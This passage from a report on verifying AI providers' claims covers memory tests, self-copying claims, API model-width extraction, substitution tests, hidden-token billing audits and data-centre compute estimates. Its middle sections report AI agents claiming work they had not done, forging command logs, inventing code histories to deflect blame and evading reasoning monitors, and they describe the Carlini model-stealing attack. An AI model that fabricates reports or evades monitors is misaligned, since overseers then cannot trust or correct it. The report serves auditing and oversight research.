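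The customer can narrow down the causes by repeating the test with a text of 600,000 tokens. If the software keeps only the last 400,000, the boundary will stay 400,000 tokens from the end. To detect a summary, the customer can plant a broad fact, such as a character's change of profession, which a summary would probably keep even if it dropped the random strings. To be certain that text was cut off, the customer would need the provider's record of what reached the model.

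A successful test is also ambiguous, because the system may return a planted string that is no longer in its context window. OpenAI describes a feature of its coding product Codex that lets Astra keep notes when the window fills up and search earlier windows, so Astra could find the string that way. Success doesn't show how much memory the server used either, since the same model might pass with its cache stored at one byte or four bits per number.

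### Testing memory between conversations

A chatbot's offer to continue where the user left off is not evidence that it has stored anything. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found one chatbot that offered to resume a previous conversation but could not, and another that confirmed a reminder it could not set.

A better test is to give the system a random string in one conversation and ask for it in a new one, with the memory feature on and then off. Suppose the string has eight characters, each drawn from 32 letters and digits. The number of possible strings is

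32⁸ ≈ 1.1 trillion

If the tester uses a fresh string in each of 40 trials and allows one guess per trial, the chance of at least one correct guess by luck is about 1 in 27 billion. With four-digit numbers it would be about 1 in 250, and higher if the tester picked the numbers by hand, because people favour certain patterns. A random-number program should choose the string rather than the chatbot, since a model often repeats the same "random" choices in a new conversation even when it has no memory of the earlier one.

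Suppose the system returns the right string in 17 of 20 trials with the feature on and in none of 20 with it off. The 17 successes show that information passed from one conversation to the next. To confirm that it came through the memory feature, the tester has to make sure the string is not in an uploaded file, a shared project or the user's saved instructions. In the three failed trials, the system may never have saved the string, because many products save only what seems useful and some may skip anything that looks like a password.

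The 20 failures with the feature off do not rule out occasional retrieval. A chatbot that retrieved old strings 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of failing all 20 trials. Even thousands of trials without a retrieval would show only that the chatbot did not use the old strings, which the provider might still have on a disk.

### "I have copied myself"

Questioning a model cannot settle whether it has copied itself or is using other servers. A language model by itself only produces text, and another program has to act on that text before a file can move. The first step is therefore to check whether the model had tools that could reach its weights or an outside computer. A chatbot without such tools that claims to have copied itself is almost certainly making it up, as o3 did when it claimed to have a laptop.

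If the model had such tools, the inspector needs to look for traces outside the model. Copying would leave records of file access and network traffic. Renting a server would require an account and a means of payment, and would eventually produce a bill.

Suppose an agent running on Mistral's Large 4 claims to have copied itself to another company's server overnight, and the network records show that it sent 40 MB. The most heavily compressed version of the model takes up 233 GB, nearly 6,000 times as much, so the weights did not leave through that connection. But 40 MB is plenty for the agent's program, its notes and an access key. With these, a second copy of the agent could run elsewhere and send its requests to the original model. The inspector would then check the provider's billing records for unexplained use of that key.

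The records have to come from systems the agent cannot alter. In a collection of failures by coding agents, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 86 cases of agents claiming to have done or investigated something without evidence that they had. In another 53, the agent forged evidence, such as logs of commands it had supposedly run. One agent that had caused a crash invented a history of code changes to deflect the blame. In the ROME case, by contrast, the first warning came from a firewall, which the agent did not control.

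A model's denial is no more reliable than its confession, and its written reasoning may not help. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to. If the network records cover every connection for the whole night and show no large transfer, the inspector can reject the claim that the weights left over the network. If the records cover only one of two connections, the claim remains unresolved, regardless of the model's answers.

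## What can a customer measure through the programming interface?

A customer who cannot rely on a model's statements can still measure its behaviour through a programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to the model and record the answers, the time they take and the number of tokens billed. The customer can use these records to estimate the model's size, test whether it is the model the provider names, and check charges for work the provider does not show.

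### Reading a model's width from its outputs

A language model's last step turns a list of numbers, called the hidden state, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's hidden width. Meta's early LLaMA models have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

The scores all come from multiplying the hidden state by one fixed table of weights:

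scores = output weights × hidden state

In a toy model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, each output is a list of five scores. Every such list is a mixture of the same two lists, and the two numbers in the hidden state give the proportions. Once a customer has two outputs that aren't multiples of each other, any further output is a mixture of those two. The rank is the number of outputs a customer can collect before every new one is a mixture of the old ones, and in practice it equals the hidden width.

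*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to measure a model's width from the scores it returns. The researchers sent many random prompts, arranged the scores in a large table and calculated its singular values, which show how strongly the table varies in each independent direction. Because computers round numbers, the values beyond the true width are tiny instead of zero, so the researchers estimated the width by counting the values before the sharpest drop. For five of six open models, the result was within one of the true width. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, has a stated width of 768 but measured 757. The researchers traced the difference to the model itself, which effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

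Commercial services did not return all the scores. OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens. The researchers could raise other tokens into the top few and recover the full list of scores a few at a time. For less than $20, they extracted the whole output table of two small models, ada and babbage, and confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo cost less than $200.

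Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the method before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores slightly so that nobody can estimate the rank accurately. Many services now return only text, so a customer has no scores to analyse.

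Even an exact width gives only a rough idea of the parameter count. A conventional model has about 12 × width² parameters per layer, four parts for attention and eight for the rest of the layer, so

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

LLaMA 65B has a width of 8,192 and 80 layers, which gives an estimate of 64 billion parameters. A customer who knows only the width has to guess the number of layers, and guessing 40 or 120 would give 32 or 97 billion. The guess is far worse for a mixture-of-experts model, because the customer cannot infer the number of experts from the width.

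### Estimating size from speed

Speed gives a limit on size that needs nothing but a clock. To produce one token, a chip has to read every active weight from its high-bandwidth memory, because the small stores next to its arithmetic units cannot hold them. It then has to read them all again for the next token, which it cannot start until it knows the previous one. For a single user,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

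Consider a model with 49 billion active parameters at one byte each, running on a chip that reads 4.8 TB per second, as NVIDIA's H200 does. The limit is

4,800 GB per second ÷ 49 GB ≈ 98 tokens per second

Each token therefore takes at least 10.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about 98 billion FLOP, would take only 0.1 milliseconds at the H100's peak rate, so faster calculation would barely reduce the time per token.

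The chip also has to read the key-value cache to generate each token, so answers should slow down as a conversation grows. With a cache of 122,880 bytes per token, a 100,000-token conversation adds 12.3 GB to each read and lowers the limit from 98 to 78 tokens per second.

A customer can turn the formula round to find the largest model that fits the observed speed:

bytes read per token ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ tokens per second

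The customer should time token generation from the first token's arrival, since the delay before it includes queueing and processing the prompt. The fastest of many runs is the most informative, because other users' requests can only slow the model down. At 100 tokens per second, a model on one H200 can read at most 48 GB from memory per token.

Providers often split a model across several chips, which raises this limit because the chips read their shares of the weights at the same time. Eight H200s together read 38.4 TB per second, so the limit is eight times higher, although the chips lose some of that gain when they exchange results.

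Many providers also use speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chips read its weights once for the group. If the large model accepts enough of the draft to advance three tokens per pass, the limit on tokens per second roughly triples. The gain is smaller for a mixture-of-experts model, because different tokens use different experts and the chips have to read more of them.

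The table shows the largest amount of weights that a speed of 100 tokens per second allows under each arrangement, ignoring the cache and all losses.

| Arrangement | Most weights read per pass | At one byte per parameter | At four bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 | 48 GB | 48 billion active | 96 billion active |
| Eight H200s | 384 GB | 384 billion active | 768 billion active |
| Eight H200s, three tokens per pass | 1,152 GB | 1.15 trillion active | 2.3 trillion active |

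The same observation thus gives upper limits of either 48 billion or 2.3 trillion active parameters, which differ by a factor of 48. A mixture-of-experts model may have many more parameters in total.

Fast output can rule out some large models, but slow output doesn't show that a model is large, because the provider may be serving many users at once or deliberately selling a slower, cheaper service. The measurement is most useful when the provider has declared its hardware. If the provider says it runs a model with 49 GB of active weights on a single H200 without speculative decoding, and the customer receives 300 tokens per second, part of that description is wrong.

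Researchers have also tried to infer a model's size from what it can do. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2021 attempt that compared models' benchmark scores with those of models of known size. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a newer method by Li, called Incompressible Knowledge Probes, which estimates parameter counts from factual capacity. The method assumes that a model has to store obscure facts in its weights because it cannot work them out by reasoning, so a larger model should store more of them.

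Both approaches assume that size and performance are related in the same way in the unknown model as in the comparison models. Better training data can raise a benchmark score without adding parameters, and a model that looks facts up with a search tool will seem larger than it is. Researchers can measure the error of these estimates on open models, but not on a closed model whose developer keeps the parameter count secret.

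### How a statistical identity test works

Customers often care more about whether they are getting the model they pay for than about its size. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys that suggest they may not be. One found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from the published model's. The other tested 24 services that resell access to well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check. One service sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, which has only 9 billion parameters.

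Asking the same question twice and comparing the answers does not settle the matter, because language models choose their words partly at random. The customer has to compare patterns over many answers. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe a method for models with published weights, which the customer can run on a trusted machine. It works as follows:

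1. The customer sends 100 ordinary prompts to the provider, once each, and generates 100 answers to every prompt with the trusted copy.
2. The trusted copy scores each answer. At every position it sorts the whole vocabulary from most to least likely and notes where the chosen token stands. The score is the average logarithm of these places, so an answer full of unlikely words gets a high score.
3. For each prompt, the customer finds where the provider's answer falls among the 100 trusted answers. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its position is 0.37.
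4. If the provider runs the same model, the 100 positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about ten in each tenth. If it runs a different one, they tend to bunch together.
5. The customer calculates how far the positions depart from an even spread and flags the provider if a genuine model would depart that far less than 5 percent of the time.

The measure in the last step is the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the n positions in ascending order, it is

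1 ÷ 12n + sum of (expected position − observed position)²

where the expected positions are evenly spaced. For five answers they are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the observed positions are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the squared differences add up to 0.55 and the statistic is about 0.57. A genuine model exceeds roughly 0.46 in only 5 percent of tests, so the customer would flag this provider. Five answers would be too few for a subtler difference.

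A dishonest provider might send only some requests to a cheaper model. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured how often the test raised an alarm as the cheaper model's share of requests rose from none to all, and averaged the rate over that range. When the cheaper model was a four-bit version of the original, the average alarm rate was 0.39 for Google's Gemma, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.64 for Llama. For eight-bit versions it was 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13, little higher than the false-alarm rate. This test would therefore usually miss a provider that halved a model's memory by storing each parameter in one byte instead of two.

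The researchers also tested live services. The test flagged Llama in at least 96 percent of trials at two providers, Nebius and Novita, compared with 6 to 9 percent for the authentic models on a different type of GPU. An older test, which compares answers character by character, flagged Mistral at a third service every time because each answer was missing a space at the start. When the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21 percent.

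### Honest providers that look dishonest

Two honest providers can run identical weights and still produce different text. Each chooses its own temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Each may also discourage repetition or place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the customer's request. Customers seldom learn of these choices.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this leads to false accusations. They tested five open models with three different system prompts (a single space, a short sentence and a customer-service text of about 50 tokens) and changed nothing else. Every alarm in these 15 cases was therefore false. The character-by-character test raised ten alarms and the rank-based test raised eight. The single space alone made the character-by-character test reject three of the five models.

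The AgentProv test looks at which tools the model chooses and ignores the wording of its answers. It presents 20 situations, each with several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three calendar programs, and asks the model to choose 50 times in each. Models acquire stable preferences among equivalent tools in training. The customer compares how often the provider's model chooses each tool with how often a model from a trusted source does, using the squared differences between these proportions as a measure of distance.

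To test whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, the customer mixes the choices from both sources, splits them randomly into two groups and measures the distance again. After 1,000 such shuffles, they flag the provider if the real distance exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled ones.

AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and never rejected a model compared with itself. When system prompts were altered, it raised one false alarm in 15 cases (7 percent), though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 32 percent. It is much weaker when the provider substitutes another model for only some requests. It detected the substitution when GPT-4o-mini answered 60 percent of the requests meant for GPT-4o, but not when it answered 50 percent.

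Customers can sometimes detect a hidden system prompt by counting the tokens in their request and comparing the total with the number the provider reports. Wang and colleagues did this for 75 services on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, and found that 44 percent departed from the model's official format. Some of these added hidden instructions.

### Separating honest settings from substitution

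*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from a difference between the effects of a provider's settings and those of occasional model substitution. Settings shift all the provider's answers together, while substitution adds a few answers that look very unusual for the claimed model.

Their test requires the published weights. It first calculates how surprising each answer is to the claimed model, compared with what that model would expect of its own answers:

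score = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. The customer then finds the one temperature at which the whole batch's scores balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. Finally, the customer counts the answers that still score above 3.

The customer can set the number of unusual answers to tolerate by running the genuine model on their own machine. The researchers ran it under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, repetition penalties, system prompts and levels of precision. For each configuration, they found the number of unusual answers that 95 percent of simulated honest tests did not exceed, and they used the highest of these numbers as the threshold. The threshold was between five and eight answers out of 200.

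The researchers, who work at TokenRhythm Technologies, collected 143,955 real responses from commercial services. At 26 honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent, and for most services it was below 1 percent. When a different model answered 10 percent of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One test costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU.

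The test's results depend heavily on which configurations it lists as legitimate. The developer of one tested model, Qwen3.8-27B, applies a presence penalty on its own service, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. When the list left out such penalties, the test wrongly flagged the developer's own service 27 percent of the time on short answers, compared with 3.5 percent when the list included them. One provider that openly adds its own system prompt still triggered alarms in 79 percent of tests with short answers and 99 percent with long ones.

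A substitute closely related to the claimed model can go undetected. One substitute tested was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version of the claimed model. When its developer served it with default settings and long answers, the detection rate never exceeded 7 percent, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. When another provider served the same model, the substitution was detected in 93 percent of tests with 400 requests and a tenth of them substituted. Evidently, the way a model is served can hide a substitution, and it can also make it look as if one has occurred when it hasn't.

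The tolerance for honest settings also explains why other tests did badly in this study. The researchers adapted the rank-based and character-by-character tests to accept the same range of configurations, and both then had a detection rate of zero for 10 percent substitution with 200 requests. An ordinary change of temperature shifts the positions in the rank-based test more than a small amount of substitution does, so a threshold loose enough to accept the temperature change also accepts the substitution.

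### Estimating how many requests a test needs

The IRIS test by Zhang and colleagues asks a model for random numbers or strings. Language models favour certain digits and patterns, which differ from model to model. The customer collects these outputs from a trusted service and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier on 179 features, such as how often each symbol appears or follows another.

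An answer that looks very unlike the genuine model's is a telltale. If the genuine model almost never produces one, the number of requests needed to see at least one is about

requests ≈ ln(1 ÷ acceptable miss rate) ÷ (share substituted × telltale rate)

Suppose half the substitute's answers reveal the substitution, and the customer accepts a 5 percent chance of missing it. If the provider uses the substitute for 10 percent of requests, the customer needs to send about 3.0 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 60 requests. If the provider uses it for 5 percent, the customer needs to send about 120.

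The number of requests needed rises faster as the substituted share shrinks if the genuine model also produces many such answers. The customer then has to detect a small increase in their number, and halving the substituted share quadruples the requests. Before the customer contacts the suspected provider, IRIS uses a small trial with known models to estimate how many requests the test will need. The trial can also show that a test would need too many requests to be worth starting.

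In one test, the researchers mixed real responses from commercial models so that 30 percent came from a substitute. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the mixture 85 percent of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs, which were marked in the trial as hard to separate. Many of those pairs were close relatives. When the customer's collection did not include the substitute, the detection rate was 78 percent. For substitutes in the collection, IRIS also estimated the substituted share to within about 4 percentage points.

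The low false-alarm rate applies when a service is compared with itself. When the researchers compared different providers of the same open model, IRIS distinguished the providers in 14 of 15 pairs. The researchers attribute this to differences in number format and in the software that performs the calculations. A customer who uses one provider as the reference for another is therefore likely to get alarms even when both run the right model.

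### Choosing between the tests

The detection rates in the table come from different tasks, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean a better test. Full substitution is much easier to detect than a change in one answer out of ten.

| Test | What it examines | Requests | Detection | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based (Zhu and colleagues) | Word choice against 100 trusted answers per prompt | 100 | 0.39–0.64 for four-bit versions, averaged over all shares | 6–9% on another GPU; 8 of 15 with altered system prompts |
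| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | Number of very surprising answers | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, at 10% substitution | At most 6.9% at 26 honest services |
| AgentProv (Wang and colleagues) | Choice among equivalent tools | 1,000 | All 630 pairs, at full substitution | 0 of 36; 1 of 15 with altered system prompts |
| IRIS (Zhang and colleagues) | Patterns in "random" strings | 80 | 85% on average, at 30% substitution, hard pairs excluded | 1.7% against the same service |

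The rank-based test and API-TAIL require the model's weights. AgentProv and IRIS can instead use the developer's official API as the reference, so they also work for closed models that a reseller offers. AgentProv accepted all nine OpenAI models that the researchers bought through OpenRouter. But if the developer of a closed model quietly runs a cheaper model on its official service, the customer has nothing authentic to compare it with.

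A provider that recognises the test could also send those requests to the genuine model. The rank-based test and API-TAIL use ordinary prompts, which are hard to tell from normal traffic, but repeated requests for random digits stand out. To test AgentProv, the researchers trained a substitute to imitate the genuine model's tool choices. The substitute passed in situations it had been trained on but failed in new ones, so a customer should keep some questions private and replace them regularly.

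Repeating a test does not help if the provider's settings, such as a system prompt, caused a false alarm, because the same settings will cause it again. After an alarm, the customer learns more by checking the token count for hidden instructions, running a test that uses different evidence and asking the provider about its settings. An inspector with access to the weights and the provider's records could also recompute individual answers.

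All these tests are also weak evidence of memory use, because they compare behaviour, and a compressed model can behave almost exactly like the original. API-TAIL even includes some compressed versions among the legitimate configurations. On short answers it almost never flagged services that use four-bit weights, though on long answers it flagged some of them in up to half of the tests. A model that passes may therefore take up only a half or a quarter of the memory the customer expects.

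### Checking the bill for hidden reasoning

Many providers hide the steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers, partly to stop competitors from training on them, but still charge for every token. The hidden part is often more than ten times as long as the answer. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a single benchmark run in which OpenAI's o3 used 111 million tokens, at a cost of $66,772. A provider that exaggerates the number of hidden tokens overcharges the customer and also overstates the computation that went into the answer.

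CoIn lets an independent auditor check the count without reading the text. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of, say, 512 tokens. It then uses a program chosen by the auditor to convert each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A token's fingerprint consists of its own embedding and that of its block.

The provider then hashes each fingerprint, producing a short code that changes completely if the fingerprint changes at all. It hashes these codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one code remains. The provider sends this final code to the auditor. If the provider later alters a fingerprint and the auditor asks for it, the auditor will detect the change.

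A customer who questions a bill selects a block and picks some of its tokens at random. The auditor then asks the provider for those tokens' fingerprints and the neighbouring codes on each token's path to the top. For a block of 4,096 tokens, each path has 12 steps. If the auditor's own calculation for a token ends in the same final code, that token was part of the original record.

A provider could still pad the record with meaningless text, so the auditor uses two small neural networks to judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. If the scores are too low, the customer selects another block for the auditor to examine. If no block scores high enough, the auditor flags the bill, and the customer can ask the provider to reveal the reasoning.

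In tests on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, an open model, CoIn detected an average of up to 94.7 percent of padded records when they contained three invented tokens for every real one. When only 10 percent of the tokens were invented, it detected 40.1 percent of the records. The network that compares blocks with answers also rejected 12 percent of genuine blocks, and the one that compares tokens with blocks rejected 17 percent. Real reasoning contains dead ends that have little to do with the final answer, so some of it looks like padding.

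CoIn works only if the provider agrees to build the record. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes PALACE, which needs less cooperation because it estimates the number of hidden tokens from the question and the visible answer. The paper reproduces a response from OpenAI's o4-mini in which 2,624 of the 2,950 billed output tokens were hidden. PALACE would estimate the hidden count from the question and the 326 visible tokens.

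PALACE makes such predictions by training a small language model on examples with the full reasoning, which the provider has to supply. A separate program sorts each question by subject and selects a version of the predictor trained for that subject. The table gives the results for a predictor with 1.5 billion parameters. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 33 percent of the true number.

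| Subject | Correct predictions | Average error per question | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88% | 18% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 36% | 7% |
| Programming | 58% | 48% | 8% |
| Medicine | 60% | 34% | 17% |

A mismatch on one mathematics question means little, since more than a third of accurate bills would fall outside the 33 percent margin. Over many questions, PALACE's overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If a provider bills 40 million hidden tokens for a large set of mathematics problems and PALACE predicts 30 million, the gap is far larger than the usual error in the total and deserves an explanation. But a provider could add 5 percent to every bill and stay within that error. Testing more questions would not necessarily reveal the overcharge, because if PALACE's predictions are consistently too high or too low, they will be on the new questions too.

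These results come from DeepSeek models, whose reasoning is open, and may not hold for closed services. A provider can also change how long its model reasons, which would make honest bills look wrong until PALACE was trained on new examples. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that dishonest providers can pass audits of hidden tokens, including CoIn and PALACE.

### What the provider's other chips are doing

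All these measurements, as well as context-length tests, cover only the computation behind the customer's own answers. Suppose a provider has 1,000 H200s and uses eight to serve the customer. The model is genuine, the bill is accurate, and the speed fits the declared hardware. The other 992 chips could be idle, serving other customers, or training an undeclared model, and the customer would get the same answers in each case.

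If all the customers combined their records, they could add up the tokens they had received and calculate the least computation the provider must have done for them. That would be a minimum for the provider's total computation, but they could not establish a maximum, however many requests they made.

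## What can be learned from power, buildings and chip purchases?

An outside observer can estimate the most computation a provider could run from its electricity supply, because every working chip draws power. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which the building has to remove. The power connections and cooling equipment are often visible from above.

### From a satellite image to megawatts

*Methodology*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains how it estimates the size of large AI data centres. Its researchers learn of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. If they know only the county, they search satellite images of it. In Madison County, Mississippi, they spotted a large area of freshly cleared land, and the buildings on it matched those at an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

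From above, an AI data centre can look like a warehouse. The researchers look for cooling units with fans on the roof or along the walls, rows of diesel backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. They then count the cooling units and fans, measure them, and estimate their capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

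IT power is the electricity that the computing hardware needs. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The whole facility draws more than its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes the total is 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others.

At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

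Estimates based on cooling equipment can be badly wrong if the researchers mistake one kind of cooler for another. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin uses air-cooled condensers, but the researchers first took them for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

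Permits and company statements provide a check. US operators normally need an air-quality permit for backup diesel generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. Operators often install enough backup for the full load, but at the largest AI sites they increasingly install less. Epoch AI compared six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

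Images can also show whether a building is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the opening of buildings at a Chinese site partly by the coloured smears that turning cooling-fan blades leave in the images. Cars parked outside and water vapour above the towers are further signs.

### The current ranking and its uncertainty

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, follows with 946 MW, and Abilene has 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

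Epoch AI expects its estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For New Carlisle, that is a range of 741 to 1,452 MW, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The figures also describe the power a site can draw, which may be more than it actually draws.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The database focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 MW when finished.

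### From megawatts to a year's computation

To get from power to chips, an observer divides the IT power by the power each installed chip needs, including its share of the server, the network and other equipment. At an assumed 1.4 kW per chip, a site with 100 MW of IT power has

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 chips

If these are H100s, each can perform at most 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on one-byte numbers. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the most the site could do is

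71,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

At 40 percent utilisation, the total is about 1.8 × 10²⁷, nearly 18 times the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US executive order. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Assumed value | Other plausible values | Computation in a year (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 100 MW | 71 to 140 MW | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| Power per installed chip | 1.4 kW | 1.7 to 1.2 kW | 1.5 to 2.1 |
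| Peak speed per chip | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 to 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Utilisation while running | 40% | 25 to 50% | 1.1 to 2.2 |
| Share of the year running | 100% | 40 to 75% | 0.7 to 1.3 |

The range for IT power is Epoch AI's factor of 1.4. The range for running time comes from *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), which allows for crashes, restarts and delays in a large Chinese training run. The ranges for power per chip and utilisation are illustrative.

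The same power can support about two and a half times as much computation at one site as at another because the chips differ. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. It estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 81,000 of these on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 on 237 MW, or 840 per megawatt, and Epoch AI projects about 1,190 per megawatt for Colossus 2.

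When Epoch AI does not know which chips a building contains, it looks at which chips the owner had bought by then and assumes they took three months to install.

Errors in power and utilisation multiply, so if the true IT power is 71 MW and the true utilisation is 25 percent, the site does 0.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, less than half the first estimate. An observer who needs a ceiling can use the highest value for each. With 140 MW and every H100 running at its peak all year, the ceiling is 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

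### The gas turbines in Memphis

In 2025 an environmental group used aerial images to check what xAI had said about its power supply. The company had built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, before the local utility could fully connect it to the grid. Gas Outlook reports that xAI brought in 35 temporary gas turbines without environmental permits, and applied for permits for 15 in January 2025. HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution* reports that Memphis mayor Paul Young said the company had told him it was operating only 15.

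In April the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, paid for a flight over the site with a thermal camera. The images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat. In the center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, its lawyer Amanda Garcia accused xAI of clearly violating the Clean Air Act and called on local health officials to act.

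The camera suited this dispute because anyone can count hot turbines and compare the number with 15. It did not measure how much electricity each one produced, and one flight cannot show how long the turbines had been running.

The images did not lead to quick enforcement. Patrick Anderson, another of the centre's lawyers, told Floodlight in *'A different set of rules'* that the group had hoped the health department would step in, but "that never happened." Thermal drones later filmed turbines at a second xAI site, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI, according to *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. The lawsuit accuses xAI of running 27 turbines in Southaven, without an air permit, to power Colossus 2.

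### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

A claim about computation is harder to check than a claim about turbines. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its model V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. It gave these figures:

| Stage | H800-hours |
|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
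| Extending the context window | 119,000 |
| Later training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

At an assumed rent of $2 per hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. Many news reports still treated the figure as the cost of developing the model.

The hours are plausible for the run itself. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to the model's published size and training data, and predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. At the H800's peak speed, which is the same as the H100's, the main training run could have performed 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the chips needed only about 15 percent utilisation. However, both calculations rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text.

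Critics focused on what the figure left out. In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) said they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, shared with its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer. These included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, and for evidence referred readers to their firm's own model of the chip market. heise online's *DeepSeek* gives their total as 60,000, including 10,000 older A100s.

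DeepSeek's figure is the rent for a single run and SemiAnalysis's is the price of a whole fleet, so both could be right. Fifty thousand chips provide 438 million chip-hours a year, and V3's run would have used 0.6 percent of them. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computation used to develop a model. On that basis, developing V3 took at least 14 million chip-hours, which would cost $28 million at the rent DeepSeek assumed.

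Two sets of documents that surfaced in 2026 did not settle the matter. In January the House Select Committee on China (2026) cited NVIDIA records that give the same 2.788 million hours for V3 as DeepSeek's own report. But the quoted sentence closely follows that report, so NVIDIA may have copied the number.

In July, a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors began to circulate. In it, Liang says the company has the equivalent of about 20,000 NVIDIA H-generation chips, according to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

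Even if it is, 20,000 equivalents could be consistent with SemiAnalysis's 50,000 chips. SemiAnalysis's count includes High-Flyer's share and probably many H20s, which calculate far more slowly than the H100. The cost of the final run remains credible but unverified, and the size of the fleet in 2024 is unknown.

### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden computing capacity as a separate problem from checking known sites. States that agreed to limit AI would have to confirm that nobody had a secret data centre or many chips spread across different places.

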